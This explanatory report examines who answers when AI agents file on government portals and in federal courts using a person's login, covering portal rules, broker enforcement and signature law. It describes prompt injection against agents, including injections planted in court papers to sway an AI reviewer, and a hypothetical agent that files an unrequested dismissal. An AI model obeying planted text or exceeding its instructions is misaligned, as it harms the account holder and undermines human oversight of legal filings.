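# Accountability When AI Agents Act Through a Person's Credentials on Government Systems

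## What happens when an AI agent logs in to a government system as a person?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as clicking, typing and submitting, to carry out a person's instruction. Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026, and users can let them sign in to websites, including the government portals where people file court papers and tax returns, apply for patents and claim benefits. An agency issues each portal account to one named person, the account holder, and treats anything done through the account as done by that person. When an agent uses the account, the portal records the agent's actions as the account holder's. If a filing turns out to be wrong or unauthorized, the account holder, the company that offers the agent (the agent provider) or the agency that runs the portal might have to answer for it.

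Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from some weeks after the launch showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers to its Pro plan. On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. On the same day Dots gained the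 ability to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). None of these figures separates out government portals, so the number of tax returns or benefit claims that agents have filed this way is unknown.

### One session from start to finish

SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* describes, from the government agency's perspective, what happens when a resident tells an AI agent to apply for a state benefits program. SpruceID sells identity systems to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the gaps it describes, but readers can follow the sequence of events without relying on its claims.

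The agency or its contractor first checks the resident's identity, often years before any AI agent is involved. It asks for evidence, such as a driver's license, and confirms that the evidence is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this identity proofing. The agency then opens an account and links it to the credentials the resident will use to prove their identity at login, such as a password and a phone app that generates one-time codes.

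An agent can get past both the password and the one-time code, which is meant to show that the person typing the password also holds the phone. The password manager 1Password has a version for Claude, Anthropic's AI model and agent, that shows the account holder which login Claude is requesting. If the account holder approves, 1Password fills in the username, password and one-time code while Claude stops reading the page. This keeps the secrets from the model, but the portal receives the same correct password and code either way. The product does not support passkeys, which are cryptographic logins stored on a device, but an account holder can get around that by logging in personally and handing the open session to Claude.

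After logging in, the agent answers the eligibility questions and uploads documents. It takes its answers from what the resident has told it and from any email or files it can access. Some of those answers call for judgment. For example, a form may ask for gross monthly income, and the agent may enter the amount of a bank deposit, which is pay after tax. The application then contains a false statement in the resident's name, and the resident may never have seen the question.

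The last screen asks for an attestation, a signed statement, often under penalty of perjury, that the filing is true. Signing usually means ticking a box or typing a name, which an agent can do as it would use any other control on the page. Whether the agent stops before signing depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company designed its agent to ask for confirmation in the chat before actions that could create a legal or financial commitment. OpenAI also requires users to take over for the most sensitive steps, but the examples Xcelcor quotes are changing a password and transferring money, not signing a declaration under penalty of perjury. A resident who types "yes" in the chat has decided to file, but may not have read the forty answers and the declaration underneath them.

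When the agent makes a submission, the portal returns a confirmation number. A typical log entry records an account identifier, a time, a network address and the action taken, so the only person it identifies is the account holder. Fuller records exist outside the portal. Meta (2026) promises Muse users a complete audit trail of the agent's actions, and Dots have an activity view that lists the steps of each task. The agency would have to request these records from the user or the agent provider. SpruceID points out that the agency cannot easily tell from the portal alone whether a real person authorized a particular action, how much authority the agent had, or whether the resident has since withdrawn that authority.

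### Authentication, authorization and attestation

A person who files alone settles three separate matters in one sitting and has no reason to distinguish them. When an agent files for that person, the three matters are no longer settled together.

Authentication, as NIST defines it, requires a claimant to prove "possession and control" of the authenticators bound to an account. The portal infers who the person is from these secrets and devices, so an agent that can use the secrets can log in as that person. NIST also describes authentication intent, meaning that a login should require the user to do something, such as press a button, to guard against malware logging in without the user's knowledge. A resident who approves a 1Password prompt has intervened, but the approval goes to the password manager and the portal receives only the code.

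Authorization determines what an account may do. The portal checks whether the account can open a particular case or submit a particular form, and an agent using the account gets the same access. People also use "authorization" to mean the resident's permission for the agent to act, which an ordinary portal does not check.

Attestation here means vouching that a statement is true. (NIST uses the word for technical data about a login device.) Under 28 U.S.C. 1746, a written declaration under penalty of perjury can stand in for a sworn affidavit in most federal matters. The declaration carries weight because a particular person has considered the facts and risks punishment for lying about them. Software doesn't face that risk, so if an agent logs in with every permission it needs and ticks the final box, but no human has read the form, nobody has vouched for what it says. The law may still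 hold the account holder to the statement, even though no one checked it.

The same gap weakens the log as evidence. Security engineers want logs to support non-repudiation, which NIST defines as protection against someone "falsely denying having performed a particular transaction." If an account holder says "my agent did that," the log entry looks the same whether or not it is true.

### Three technical set-ups

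What the portal can detect depends partly on where the agent runs and how it gets in.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent works in the user's own browser. Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, works on the page the user has open, with the accounts the user is already signed in to, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. ChatGPT can also use an existing signed-in Chrome session, according to OpenAI. The user completes the login, including the second factor, before the agent takes over. The traffic comes from the user's usual computer and network address, so the portal has very little evidence that an agent is acting. Anthropic's desktop app also has a separate browser that can import cookies, the small files a site uses to remember that someone has logged in. By default, the import tool leaves banking, email and single sign-on sites unticked.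 The single sign-on category seems to include Login.gov, the shared sign-in service for US federal agencies, whose rules ban automated access.

In a second arrangement, used by OpenAI's cloud browser and Meta's Muse, the agent runs on the provider's servers and can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta keeps credentials in secure storage on a virtual machine dedicated to that user, where Muse can use them without seeing them. OpenAI says that a password typed into its sign-in form goes straight to the remote browser and that ChatGPT does not store it. In OpenAI's browser, the site stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits. The protection from hiding the password ends at login, as Vargas (2026) pointed out in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*. After that, the agent operates inside the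 account with the account holder's full powers.

Agents on a provider's servers are in principle easier to spot because their traffic comes from a data center. OpenAI also attaches a digital signature to its cloud browser's requests. Websites can use the signature to recognize the agent and block it, but a portal that does not check for it will log the agent's visit as an ordinary one.

In the third arrangement, the agent does not use the person's login. The account holder signs in to the portal once and approves a list of permissions. The portal then issues an access token, which lets software use the service within set limits without holding the password. A token might allow software only to read last year's records for thirty days. Because the agency issues the token to a particular piece of software, it can record both the software and the person in its log. If the agency has not built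 this system, an agent can use only the web pages made for people.

### Impersonation and delegation

The first two arrangements are forms of impersonation, though the word does not imply fraud here. The agent acts through the account holder's own login, and the portal records only the account holder. The alternative is delegation, where the portal can identify the person, whoever acts for that person, and the limits of the authority given. For example, a daughter who has her father's permission to pay his property tax with his password is impersonating him. If she has registered a power of attorney with the tax office and logs in as herself, she is his delegate, and the office knows whom to call about a mistake.

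A token can support delegation if it identifies the agent and specifies what the agent may do. Few governments offer such tokens to members of the public who use personal agents, and SpruceID says that no government has an agent-authorization system in production at scale. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to help access systems tell agents from humans and link each agent to a specific user. The initial work covers only agents that organizations run on their own systems. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources and leaves public-facing and individual agents for possible later rounds. It would therefore not cover a resident's Dot, which is an external agent to a benefits agency.

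### How government portals differ from shops

Private websites have the same problem with agents, and some have responded harshly. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A diner who loses a Resy account can phone the restaurant or use another service, but someone locked out of a state unemployment system has to deal with the same agency, because no other agency pays that benefit, though they may be able to apply by post or in person.

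A government account is also harder to replace than a shopping account, because a shopper can open a second one with a new email address. A tax or benefits account is tied to one verified person's legal identity and history, and a false entry stays in that history until somebody corrects it.

The filings have legal effect, and some mistakes in them are permanent. Spouses who file a joint federal tax return generally cannot switch to separate returns after the filing deadline. A patent applicant who leaves a feature out of the application cannot add it later, because 35 U.S.C. 132 bars new matter. A new application could include the feature but would get a later filing date. Someone whose agent buys the wrong jacket may have a return guarantee, which no one sells for tax returns. Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, and Meta advertises free cover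 for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases.

Agent providers seem to recognize some of this, though their advice varies. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to government accounts and strongly advises against using the extension to handle legal documents. It also lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, but elsewhere says Claude may do so with confirmation. Read literally, the ban would stop Claude at the Social Security number on most government forms. One of OpenAI's sample tasks is finding an appointment at the DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses, and preparing the booking for the user's approval. This is among the least risky kinds of official business, but the same sign-in mechanism would work on any portal that accepts a password and a code and does not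 block the browser.

### Who might answer

The account holder is the obvious candidate for responsibility, having chosen the agent and given it access. Sometimes the account holder is a professional, such as a lawyer or tax preparer, who files for a client and owes duties to both the client and the court or agency. The agent's provider decides when the software pauses for approval, and a second company may have built the underlying model. A password manager may have supplied the login. The agency chose what its portal checks and whether to offer a way to delegate access. An outsider may also be at fault, for instance by planting text in a document that the agent reads as an instruction and follows, which is known as prompt injection.

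Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude takes for them, including compliance with any website's restrictions on automated access. Terms like these can allocate responsibility between a company and its customer, but neither the agency that received the filing nor the client whose case it concerned agreed to them.

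## Do the rules of government portals allow it, and how are they enforced?

Whether an AI agent may use a person's login depends on the portal. The *Rules of Use* for Login.gov, which the US General Services Administration (GSA) runs, prohibit automated access outright. Services Australia's *myGov terms of use* (2025) prohibit people from using bots on Australia's national portal without written permission. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) lets software help with a filing as long as a human holds the account and signs. On HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance marketplace, a regulation forbids licensed insurance agents and brokers to automate their work unless the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the marketplace, has approved it in writing. Court and tax portals have their own login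 rules.

CMS has suspended hundreds of brokers, but neither CMS nor the auditors who reviewed its controls attributed any of the misconduct to AI agents.

| Portal | Who may use the login | Software acting in the account | Main sanctions | Where the rule is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login.gov | The account holder, who must keep login details confidential | Banned, including logging in and submitting forms | Loss of access | Terms of use |
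| US patent office | One natural person per account, with no sharing | Not banned, but the person must sign personally and answers for the tool's access | Loss of the account, rejection of the paper, professional discipline | Regulations for signatures; account agreements and terms of use for access |
| myGov | The account holder only | Bots banned without written permission | Locked, suspended or terminated account | Terms of use |
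| Federal health insurance marketplace (brokers) | The broker who created the account | Scripts and other automation banned without advance written approval | Suspension, termination, fines | Regulation and signed agreement |

### Login.gov before and after the login

Section 5 of the *Rules of Use* lists what GSA counts as automated access: creating accounts, authenticating, scraping data, submitting forms and circumventing security. Users "must access it manually." An agent that enters a Login.gov password therefore breaks the rule, even if the account holder approved the login. Read literally, the rule would also apply to a person whose browser fills in a saved password. GSA almost certainly did not intend that, since it accepts passkeys and other software-based logins.

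The harder case is an account holder who logs in personally and then hands the open session to an AI agent, as Claude in Chrome allows. By then the browser has moved from Login.gov to the website of a "partner", GSA's term for the agency that pays the benefit or takes the application.

Going by its wording, section 5 probably no longer applies at that point. It prohibits automated access "to Login.gov," and the rest of the document treats Login.gov and its partners' services as separate. For example, Login.gov does not collect what a user tells a partner directly, and the closing provisions describe an agreement about the Login.gov website and services. The ban on automated "form submissions" is some evidence that section 5 also covers partner sites, where people fill in most of their government forms. But the phrase also makes sense if it covers only Login.gov's own forms for opening an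 account and proving identity.

Even under this reading, an agent breaks the rule if it logs in again after the partner's session expires and the browser returns to Login.gov. The account holder has also promised to keep login information confidential, which is hard to reconcile with typing a password into a browser on an agent provider's server, even if the model never sees the password. The partner agency may also have its own ban.

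GSA has some means of detecting automation. When someone proves their identity through Login.gov, the service looks for automated or fraudulent activity by assessing their device and recording how they use the keyboard, mouse and touchscreen. It stores the behavioral data in a form that does not identify the person. The *Rules of Use* describe this check only for identity proofing, which most users go through once, so an agent that starts using an account after its owner has passed the check would not face it.

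GSA may revoke access for a violation. The rules include no notice period or appeal process for revocation. Because one Login.gov account gives access to many agencies' services, a person could lose access to several of them for something an AI agent did on one. Users also cannot treat lax enforcement as permission, because GSA states that failing to enforce a rule does not waive it.

### The patent office treats the agent as a tool

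USPTO published its guidance in April 2024, before personal agents were common, but the guidance already covered software that could complete forms, look up information on the office's websites and upload documents. The office applied its existing rules on accounts, signatures and access, and did not ban such software or the use of AI in drafting. It imposes no general duty to disclose that AI helped.

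Only natural persons can have a USPTO.gov account, because opening one means agreeing individually to the office's terms. Account holders may not share their accounts. A practitioner (a lawyer or other professional who files for clients) can sponsor support staff such as paralegals, who then use their own accounts. USPTO says practitioners may not sponsor an AI tool, and that an AI system does not count as a "user" of the filing systems.

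Someone who uses an AI tool to submit documents is responsible for making sure it does not exceed authorized access, which includes keeping it out of applications the person has no right to open. A tool that queries the office's databases unusually often also breaks the terms of use, and the office will cut off access without notice. It directs people who want large amounts of data to its bulk downloads. Users who violate the rules can lose their accounts, and the office warns of civil or criminal liability under laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized computer access.

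The rule on signatures is stricter, because the person named as signing must enter the signature personally. A secretary may not type it for a practitioner, even on the practitioner's instructions, and neither may an AI tool. An agent can therefore prepare a filing and upload the attachments, but it has to leave the signature box for the signer.

Anyone who signs or submits a paper also certifies that its statements are true to their knowledge and that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The office says, "Simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry." A person who signs without reading what the agent wrote makes a false certification, even though the signature is genuine. The office can strike the paper, end the proceedings or refer a practitioner to its disciplinary office.

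Together, USPTO's rules forbid delegation, in which an agent has a separate account sponsored by a responsible human, but leave open impersonation, in which the agent uses the person's own account and the log doesn't show its involvement. The ban on sharing accounts does not clearly rule out impersonation, because it concerns other "users" and the office says software is not one. A person who gives the password to an agent provider is in a weaker position, since the provider is a separate company.

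In 2024 a person could file a new patent application without an account, but USPTO's *Updated Legal Framework for Patent Electronic System* (2025) requires every user of the electronic system to register and verify their identity, either by mailing a paper form or through the identity company ID.me. USPTO still allows sponsorship and lists the requirements in a separate document. An agent that files a patent application electronically now has to work through a verified person's account.

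The 2025 framework replaces all earlier versions, including the one the AI guidance relied on for its account rules. The notice announcing the framework does not mention the guidance, so whether the guidance still applies is unconfirmed. The guidance also opens by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the guidance were withdrawn, the personal signature requirement and the duty of inquiry would remain because they come from the office's regulations. The statement that nobody may sponsor an AI tool is less certain to survive, though a requirement that every user verify their identity has much the same effect.

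### Australia's myGov excludes software by name

myGov is a gateway to Australian government services, much as Login.gov is in the United States. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, requires an account holder to be an individual human being and gives "robot" and "software program" as examples of what an account holder cannot be.

That clause stops an agent from having its own account. Two others apply to a person who lends an agent theirs. Account holders must not let "someone else" sign in or use the account, and they may not use software such as bots or scraper tools to access, monitor or copy myGov without written permission. The second clause covers an agent that signs in to lodge a claim, because the agent is software accessing myGov, although the clause's heading is about monitoring and copying, which suggests that Services Australia had data harvesting in mind.

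The terms also deal with responsibility, more directly than the Login.gov rules do. Account holders are responsible for everything another person does with their account if they gave that person their sign-in details or failed to take reasonable steps to keep the details safe. The terms are written for a human helper or intruder, so a court might have to decide whether they also cover software. An account holder would struggle to explain why lending the login to software should carry less responsibility than lending it to a person.

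Services Australia can lock, suspend or terminate a myGov account at any time and for any reason. As with Login.gov, the services that people reach through myGov may have their own terms, so permission to use a bot on myGov would not necessarily extend to the tax office or the benefits agency.

### What legal force the rules have

The Login.gov and myGov terms are contracts that people accept to get an account. US courts generally enforce online terms that a user had to click to accept, but an agency seldom needs to go to court because it can close the account itself. Whether breaking such terms can also be a crime is a separate question under the CFAA.

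Guidance has less force than binding rules. USPTO states that its AI guidance "does not have the force and effect of law." CMS's *Marketplace Consumer Consent and Compliance* (2024), training slides for brokers, carries a similar disclaimer, except for anything a contract incorporates. Such documents still matter to an account holder because they show how the agency interprets binding rules.

The marketplace's ban on scripts is now also a regulation, so it binds the people it covers whether or not they have agreed to it. In November 2018, CMS told brokers that it could disable their accounts immediately and permanently if they used scripts to search for people or submit enrollments. The notice, which the insurer Community Health Choice passed on in *Proper Uses of CMS Systems* (2018), presented the ban as one of the terms and conditions for using CMS systems. The regulation, 45 CFR 155.220,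 forbids "scripting and other automation of interactions with CMS Systems" without CMS's advance written approval (eCFR, *Ability of States to permit agents and brokers and web-brokers*). In 2018 CMS exempted scripts that used its public programming interfaces, but the regulation contains no such express exemption, so a broker who wants to use an AI agent would be wise to ask CMS first.

Brokers also sign a privacy and security agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department. The agreement HHS published defines "CMS Systems" to include HealthCare.gov, the portal where brokers log in and, where applicable, the private websites where brokers can enroll people. According to CMS's 2024 slides, the agreement also makes the broker solely liable, financially and legally, for a breach of consumers' personal information in the broker's possession. A broker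 who gives client files to an AI agent takes on that risk.

HHS can end a broker's right to enroll people through the marketplace if it finds it more likely than not that the broker violated the regulation or the agreement, and the violation is serious enough. It normally gives 30 days' notice, and the broker can ask for reconsideration. HHS may also refuse future agreements and impose fines. The regulation excuses a broker who gave incorrect information in good faith and with reasonable cause, but this defense does not cover violations of the ban on automation. A broker whose AI agent entered the wrong income might therefore be excused for the error but still be penalized for using the agent.

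These rules apply to brokers, not to people buying insurance for themselves. CMS's *The Do’s and Don’ts of Assisting Consumers on HealthCare.gov* tells brokers that only the consumer may log in to a HealthCare.gov account, and that a broker may not work inside it even by screen sharing or remote access. The 2024 slides state that a consumer's consent never authorizes a broker to enter the account. A licensed, trained broker with a verified identity is therefore barred from doing what a consumer's personal AI agent could do in seconds. The broker regulation does not address software that consumers use for themselves, so whether they may use such an agent depends on the site's other terms.

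### Shared logins and suspended brokers

Insurers pay brokers for enrolling people, and some brokers have enrolled people or switched their plans without asking them. From January through August 2024, CMS received 183,553 complaints about unauthorized enrollments and 90,863 about unauthorized plan switches (CMS, 2024). A victim can lose access to a doctor or have to repay tax credits that the broker obtained by reporting a false income.

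Shared logins seem to have made the problem worse. *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reports that CMS activity data showed some brokers running 600 to 1,000 searches for people in a single day and some submitting more than 800 enrollments. Over a twelve-hour day, 800 enrollments is one every 54 seconds. CMS took such figures as a possible sign that several people were using one login. A script would produce much the same activity, and the audit does not establish which it was.

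CMS already had a defense against login sharing. Its 2018 notice said a second login would end the first session, which would "effectively prevent multiple people from using the same login credentials." But most marketplace enrollments go through brokers on CMS-approved private websites, known as enhanced direct enrollment sites. A broker could connect a CMS account to one of these sites and stay connected for 30 days, which may have let people avoid this check.

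In March 2024, CMS required the sites to match each user's details to their CMS login and to make brokers log in again every 12 hours. In an undated security reminder, CMS told brokers never to share their passwords or second factors, and not to use the same credentials on different devices. CMS officials told the auditors that login sessions per broker then fell sharply, including among the heaviest users, and took this as evidence that brokers were sharing credentials less.

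The change would do less to stop an AI agent. A broker could log in each morning and let the agent use the session for the next 12 hours. The broker could also give the agent a password manager that supplies the codes, in which case the agent might not need a human even to log in.

From June through October 2024, CMS suspended 850 brokers on a different legal basis, reasonable suspicion of fraud or abusive conduct involving unauthorized enrollments or plan switches. The suspended brokers could not enroll anyone through the marketplace or collect the related commissions. The announcement does not mention password sharing or automation, so the suspensions are evidence of how CMS treats suspected misuse of access, but not of how it enforces the login rules alone.

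CMS later reinstated these brokers. *Regulator Presses CCIIO On Broker Reinstatements* (Lotven, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the head of the marketplace, Peter Nelson, considered reinstatement necessary to protect the brokers' due process rights. At least one state regulator objected that the decision undercut consumer protection. In May, CMS told GAO that it had reinstated 850 brokers to follow its own statutory and regulatory procedures more closely. The regulation allows a suspension of up to 90 days on reasonable suspicion, during which the broker can submit evidence in response. To keep a broker out for longer, HHS has to terminate the broker's agreement.

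Brokers had complained about mistakes well before then. *Marketplace Mismanagement*, by the trade group National Association of Benefits and Insurance Professionals (NABIP), counts 678 terminations and 491 reinstatements from June through September 2024, based on the government's published list. NABIP has an interest in presenting its members as wronged, and a reinstatement on procedural grounds does not prove innocence. Still, CMS had trouble sustaining its sanctions against licensed professionals, even though it could review their enrollments. An agency that suspended members of the public because their clicks looked automated would have weaker evidence.

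### What changed after the suspensions

From July 19, 2024, CMS also blocked brokers' accounts from changing an enrollment unless the broker was already associated with it. A new broker had to join a three-way call with the consumer and the marketplace's call center, or have the consumer make the change. By October CMS reported that complaints about unauthorized plan changes had dropped by about 30 percent, plan changes involving a broker by nearly 70 percent, and changes to the broker who receives the commission by nearly 90 percent. That month it began blocking brokers' applications that lacked a verifiable Social Security number.

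CMS also stopped anyone from adding or changing a broker's identification number through HealthCare.gov, according to its undated notice *Immediate Changes to Reduce Unauthorized Marketplace Activities*. In the same notice, CMS repeated that brokers may never log in to a consumer's account.

Despite the improvement CMS reported in 2024, GAO found that confirmed consumer complaints of unauthorized enrollments and plan switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, though some of each year's complaints concern the previous plan year. CMS still did not check that a consumer had consented before a broker acted, and brokers often only had to attest to consent, for example by ticking a box. Any of about 96,000 registered brokers could open a consumer's full record by attesting to consent and entering the consumer's name and date of birth. On the three-way calls, the call center confirmed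 identity with details that might be public, and CMS officials acknowledged that people had posed as consumers.

Brokers resisted stricter login rules. From August 29, 2025, CMS made them reconnect their accounts after 30 minutes of inactivity, according to *CMS Announces New Security Requirement for EDE Logins* by NAIFA, an association of insurance and financial advisors. NAIFA had warned that the policy could make it harder for people to get coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Federal policy that agents said hindered ACA health enrollments is rescinded* (2025) describes the end of what appears to be the same policy, which brokers' groups had called a burden. The timeout would have inconvenienced a person who took a break more than an AI agent that stayed active.

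Enforcement intensified again in 2026. In July, CMS accused 100 brokers of submitting applications without Social Security numbers (Cirrone and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations*). This time it announced notices of intent to terminate (Rupe, 2026, *Industry groups urge caution in the wake of CMS action*). In September, it stopped registering new brokers for 2027 and said it would end coverage for more than 760,000 people whose enrollment it considered unauthorized (Hughes, 2026, *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees*). NABIP sued over the registration freeze on October 15 (Casolo, 2026, *Agent, broker group sues CMS to block ACA registration freeze*).

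These measures also affect people other than the brokers who broke the rules. *CMS tightens ACA broker access rules before open enrollment* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a process in which insurers contact people with suspect policies, which are those sold through a broker with no premium to pay and no Social Security or immigration number on file. Insurers report the policies they cannot verify after 60 days so that CMS can cancel the coverage. Someone who wanted the insurance but missed the insurer's letter could lose it.

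CMS also plans to keep brokers out of a consumer's account until the consumer authorizes them, and HHS told GAO that it was preparing to require a one-time confirmation, such as a passcode, before a broker can act. The state marketplaces in California, Georgia and New Mexico already use passcodes, though California also accepts a three-way call. Officials from two of these three marketplaces said that unauthorized enrollment was not a significant issue for state marketplaces. A passcode ties the broker's authority to something the consumer holds, but it is less reliable evidence of a human decision when the consumer's own agent can read the text message and enter the code.

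### Visa appointments and trademark filings

Other agencies have canceled the transaction itself. In March 2025 the US Embassy in India announced that it was canceling about 2,000 visa appointments made by bots and suspending the scheduling privileges of the accounts involved. The embassy blamed agents and fixers, meaning human middlemen, and described their software as bots, not AI agents. An applicant who had paid a middleman for one of these appointments would have lost it, even if they didn't know a bot had booked it.

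USPTO did something similar in December 2021, when it ended thousands of trademark applications that a filing firm in Shenzhen had submitted in breach of the agency's signature rules and website terms. Those filings predate AI agents, but an agent would break the same rule on personal signatures by typing its user's name. As with the visa appointments, the loss fell partly on customers who had relied on someone else to file properly.

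### The objection to blanket bans

A ban on all automation can shut out people who cannot use a portal without software. Screen readers and voice control have long read pages aloud and clicked buttons for people who cannot see a screen or hold a mouse. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their electronic systems accessible to people with disabilities. GSA requires people to access Login.gov manually and states no exception for assistive software, though it seems very unlikely to revoke a blind user's account over a screen reader. An AI agent that explains a benefits form, asks the questions aloud and enters the answers does a similar job, and the *Rules of Use* contain no test for distinguishing such an agent from assistive software.

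Someone who controls a computer by voice or with a single switch may not move through a page as other users do, and GSA does not explain in the rules how the behavioral checks allow for this. People who fail identity proofing get instructions for seeking redress, but Login.gov has no process for bypassing the standard requirements.

Cost is another part of the objection. USPTO itself acknowledges that AI tools could lower the barriers to practicing before the office and the expense of doing so, which would most help inventors who cannot afford a patent attorney. The argument is weaker for health insurance, because brokers charge consumers nothing and people can also get help from navigators, who are trained and may not take payment for selling plans. But brokers are free to consumers because they earn commissions, and those commissions led some brokers to enroll people without asking them.

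But agencies can point to the harm an intruder can do. Services Australia warns that one could redirect a person's payments. When a portal receives the right password followed by automated clicks, the agency cannot tell whether they come from a resident's agent or a thief's script, and GSA gives security and integrity as its reasons for keeping both out. If a rule admitted any agent whose user had consented, agencies would face the problem CMS has with brokers, who can claim consent by ticking a box. Two groups told the auditors that the consent paperwork is also easy to forge.

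Those arguments are strongest for bulk searches, where speed multiplies the damage, and for signatures, where the law calls for one person's considered statement. They are weaker when a disabled resident uses software to fill in their own form, then checks and signs it themselves. CMS and Services Australia allow automation with written permission, but a company with a compliance department is much more likely to get that permission than someone with one claim to file. Login.gov's rules have no procedure for granting permission.

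## Who answers for a court filing an agent submits?

In the US federal courts, the lawyer whose account submitted a filing normally answers for it, and people without lawyers answer for their own. Judges have held lawyers responsible when the lawyers had lent their logins to filing services, other law firms and, in one appeal, the client. No published decision seems to involve an AI agent that submitted a paper itself, so lawyers have to infer who would be responsible from the filing rules and these older cases. The answer is least certain when an agent files something the account holder never asked for.

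### How a paper reaches the docket

Lawyers file through CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), and the public reads the resulting records through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). To file, a person needs a PACER account and separate authorization from the court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

The filer chooses the case and the type of document, uploads the file and submits it. Under the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California's *Electronic Case Filing Procedures* (2023), the login lets a filer make entries on the official docket, the court's list of everything filed in a case. The system then emails a notice of electronic filing, which replaces the old "Filed" stamp. An agent's mistake can therefore be on the record before anyone at the court has read the filing.

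Most agents that reach CM/ECF will probably use a lawyer's account, because federal courts generally require lawyers to file electronically but let people without lawyers do so only where a court order or local rule allows it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Bates, 2017) says that some people without lawyers are fully capable of filing electronically. The committee, which drafts the rules, still thought the risks of opening the system to all of them outweighed the benefits for the time being.

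### When a login counts as a signature

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5(d)(3)(C), an electronic filing counts as a person's signature if it is made through that person's account, the person authorized it, and the person's name is on the signature block. This is true no matter who clicks "submit," whereas the patent office requires signers to enter their own signatures.

The drafters added the condition about authorization late. In the draft published in August 2016, a lawyer's user name and password, together with the name on the signature block, served as the signature. Some commenters thought this might mean printing the password on the paper, and others asked who the "attorney of record" would be on a party's first filing. Bates reported that the committee had switched to "an authorized filing" made through a person's account. In the final text, which CustomsMobile reproduces,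 the account holder must authorize the filing. The rule took effect on December 1, 2018.

The committee added the word "authorized" to the rule to fix clumsy drafting, and its 2017 note does not define it. Under the 2016 version, anything an AI agent filed with a lawyer's password and name would have counted as signed by the lawyer. Under the current rule, a lawyer can argue that a filing they never authorized is unsigned, and Rule 11 requires a court to strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly corrects the omission. But the lawyer would have to overcome a presumption in some courts, such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the person whose account filed a document signed it.

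### What the account holder has authorized

A lawyer who reads a finished motion and tells an agent to file it in a named case has clearly authorized that filing. Authorization is less clear when the instruction is general and the agent fills in the rest.

Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to "close out the Smith case," meaning to archive the file and send the last bill. The agent instead files a notice of voluntary dismissal, which can end a federal lawsuit in its early stages without a judge's approval. The lawyer did not intend to dismiss the case, but a court might decide that the instruction was broad enough to cover the filing, especially if the lawyer had previously let the agent choose what to file.

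A lawyer can more easily disown a filing made in the wrong case than one made at the wrong time. If the agent files the Smith motion in the Jones case, the lawyer approved the document but never approved filing it there. But a lawyer who approves a motion on Monday and says "file it by Friday" has authorized a filing on Thursday, even if the other side conceded the point on Wednesday and the lawyer forgot to tell the agent not to file.

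An opponent might also influence what the agent does. *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a Connecticut judge took away a self-represented plaintiff's access to electronic filing after finding prompt injections in his papers, at least one of which was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule. A lawyer's agent that reads the other side's papers and can also file could be manipulated in the same way. If planted text caused a filing, the lawyer could fairly deny having authorized it, but would have to explain why software that reads an opponent's papers was able to file.

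### The duties to inquire and to supervise

Under Rule 11 and its bankruptcy counterpart, Rule 9011, a person who signs a court paper also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are tenable and its factual claims have support. In *Harrington v. Synergy Law, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont described the test as objective, based on what a competent lawyer would have done at the time of filing. The lawyer in the Monday-to-Friday example therefore needs an inquiry that is still reasonable on Thursday.

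Together, the two rules expose a lawyer who gives an agent wide authority and reads nothing. Because the agent was authorized to file, its filing counts as signed by the lawyer, and that signature certifies an inquiry that nobody made. If the agent exceeded its authority, the lawyer may not have signed at all. But Rule 11 also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who discovers the unauthorized filing and then relies on it in argument has taken responsibility for it.

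Lawyers have a separate duty to supervise the people who help them. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers' work is compatible with the lawyers' own obligations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to AI in *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in a criminal appeal, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours, but the principal brief, whose file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results," still contained three invented quotations.

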